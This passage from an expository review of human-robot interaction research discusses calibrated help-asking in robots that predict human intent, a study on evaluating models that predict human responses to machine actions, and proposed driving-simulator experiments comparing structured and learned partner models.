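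With this method, a poor partner model leads to extra questions. In one simulated task, a robot car and a human-driven car had to cross a room through five narrow hallways, and the robot had to predict which hallway the human would take. The table shows the results with three predictors of increasing quality.

| Predictor | Success without asking | Success with calibrated questions | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
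| Weakest | 59% | 86% | 27% |
| Better | 68% | 87% | 4% |
| Best | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With the weakest predictor, an earlier calibration method that adjusts only the threshold succeeded about as often, but had a help rate of 58%. In a harder test, a real robot arm sorted household objects by a rule the person had in mind, with a 2024 vision-language model as the predictor. The arm succeeded in 76% of tasks but asked for help in 87% of them. The calibration worked, but it could make up for the predictor's errors only by having the robot ask for help often.

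The guarantee covers the average failure rate over scenarios like those used for calibration, not the rate for each person, and it no longer applies if someone moves the crates. The method also needs a finite list of intents and a person who can explain which one they have. The 400 scenarios are little data compared with what a flexible partner model may need, but each must come with a known intent. Collecting the scenarios took about eight hours for the experiments with real robots.

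### How to evaluate predictions about people

Few studies test whether a model can predict how a person will respond to a machine's action. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) sets three conditions for such a test. The system or the experimenter must choose the action, a real person must respond, and the researchers must compare the response with a prediction that took the action into account.

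A model that predicts recorded outcomes well may still fail to predict the effect of an action. In a recorded negotiation, for example, people may offer a concession because they already expect a deal. A model could learn that agreement follows concessions without learning whether a concession would help in other circumstances. The black-box predictor in the merging task had a related problem because its training recordings contained no examples of the action that mattered.

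Jiang and Wang examined 113 studies and found that only two met all three conditions in their main evaluation. One predicted how learners would respond to steps in an educational game, and the other predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail. Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked study did not qualify because its model of the human player received only the game state, not the agent's next move. None of the 25 studies of language models qualified. The search may have missed others, since it found both qualifying studies only in a late, targeted round.

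In the educational game, the teaching policy chosen with the model earned less reward as the model became better at predicting learners it had not seen before. This is another reason for researchers to measure reward separately from prediction accuracy.

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment in which an assistant negotiates with a person. Before each test message, the researchers would record the model's predicted probability that the person will accept if the assistant makes a concession, and if it instead repeats its offer with a reason. They would then choose one of the two messages at random and score the prediction for that message by (*p* − *Y*)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the predicted probability and *Y* is 1 if the person accepts and 0 if not. Lower scores are better: a prediction of 0.8 would score 0.04 if the person accepted and 0.64 if they refused. The model would have to beat one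 given only the conversation and one given only the type of message. Otherwise, a good score might reflect only how agreeable the person was or how well concessions work on average.

### A comparison that could settle the choice

The same approach could show how much data a flexible partner model needs before it outperforms a structured one. People would drive the other car in a version of the merging task, using a driving simulator so that nobody was at risk. One self-driving car would use the structured model, another a black-box predictor, and a third the structured model with a network that learns to correct its mistakes. All three would have the same vehicle dynamics and planner. The researchers would train each on 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 recorded encounters, then test it with people who were not in the recordings.

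In some test encounters, the car would choose at random between merging and waiting, and the researchers would score its prediction of the driver's response. In the rest, the car would follow its own plan, and the researchers would measure the reward, including any loss to the other driver. They would then repeat the test with a planner that looks further ahead. If the structured model lost its lead, that lead probably depended on two errors cancelling out, as with the aggressive driver.

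The experiment should also include a directly trained car, which would practise in the same vehicle simulator with partners built from the same recordings. It should include a car that ignores the other driver as well, because a robot that ignored people did surprisingly well in the tower-building study. Finally, the researchers would change the road layout without retraining any of the cars.

The most useful result would be a graph of reward against the number of recorded encounters. If the flexible model began to earn more reward than the structured one after a few dozen encounters, and still did so on the new road, developers would have little reason to rely on strong assumptions about people. If it needed thousands of encounters, or earned less whenever the road changed, a structured model would be the better choice wherever data about people is scarce. The number of encounters needed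 would probably differ between tasks, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison in at least one task, such as cooking, where the person has a private goal.
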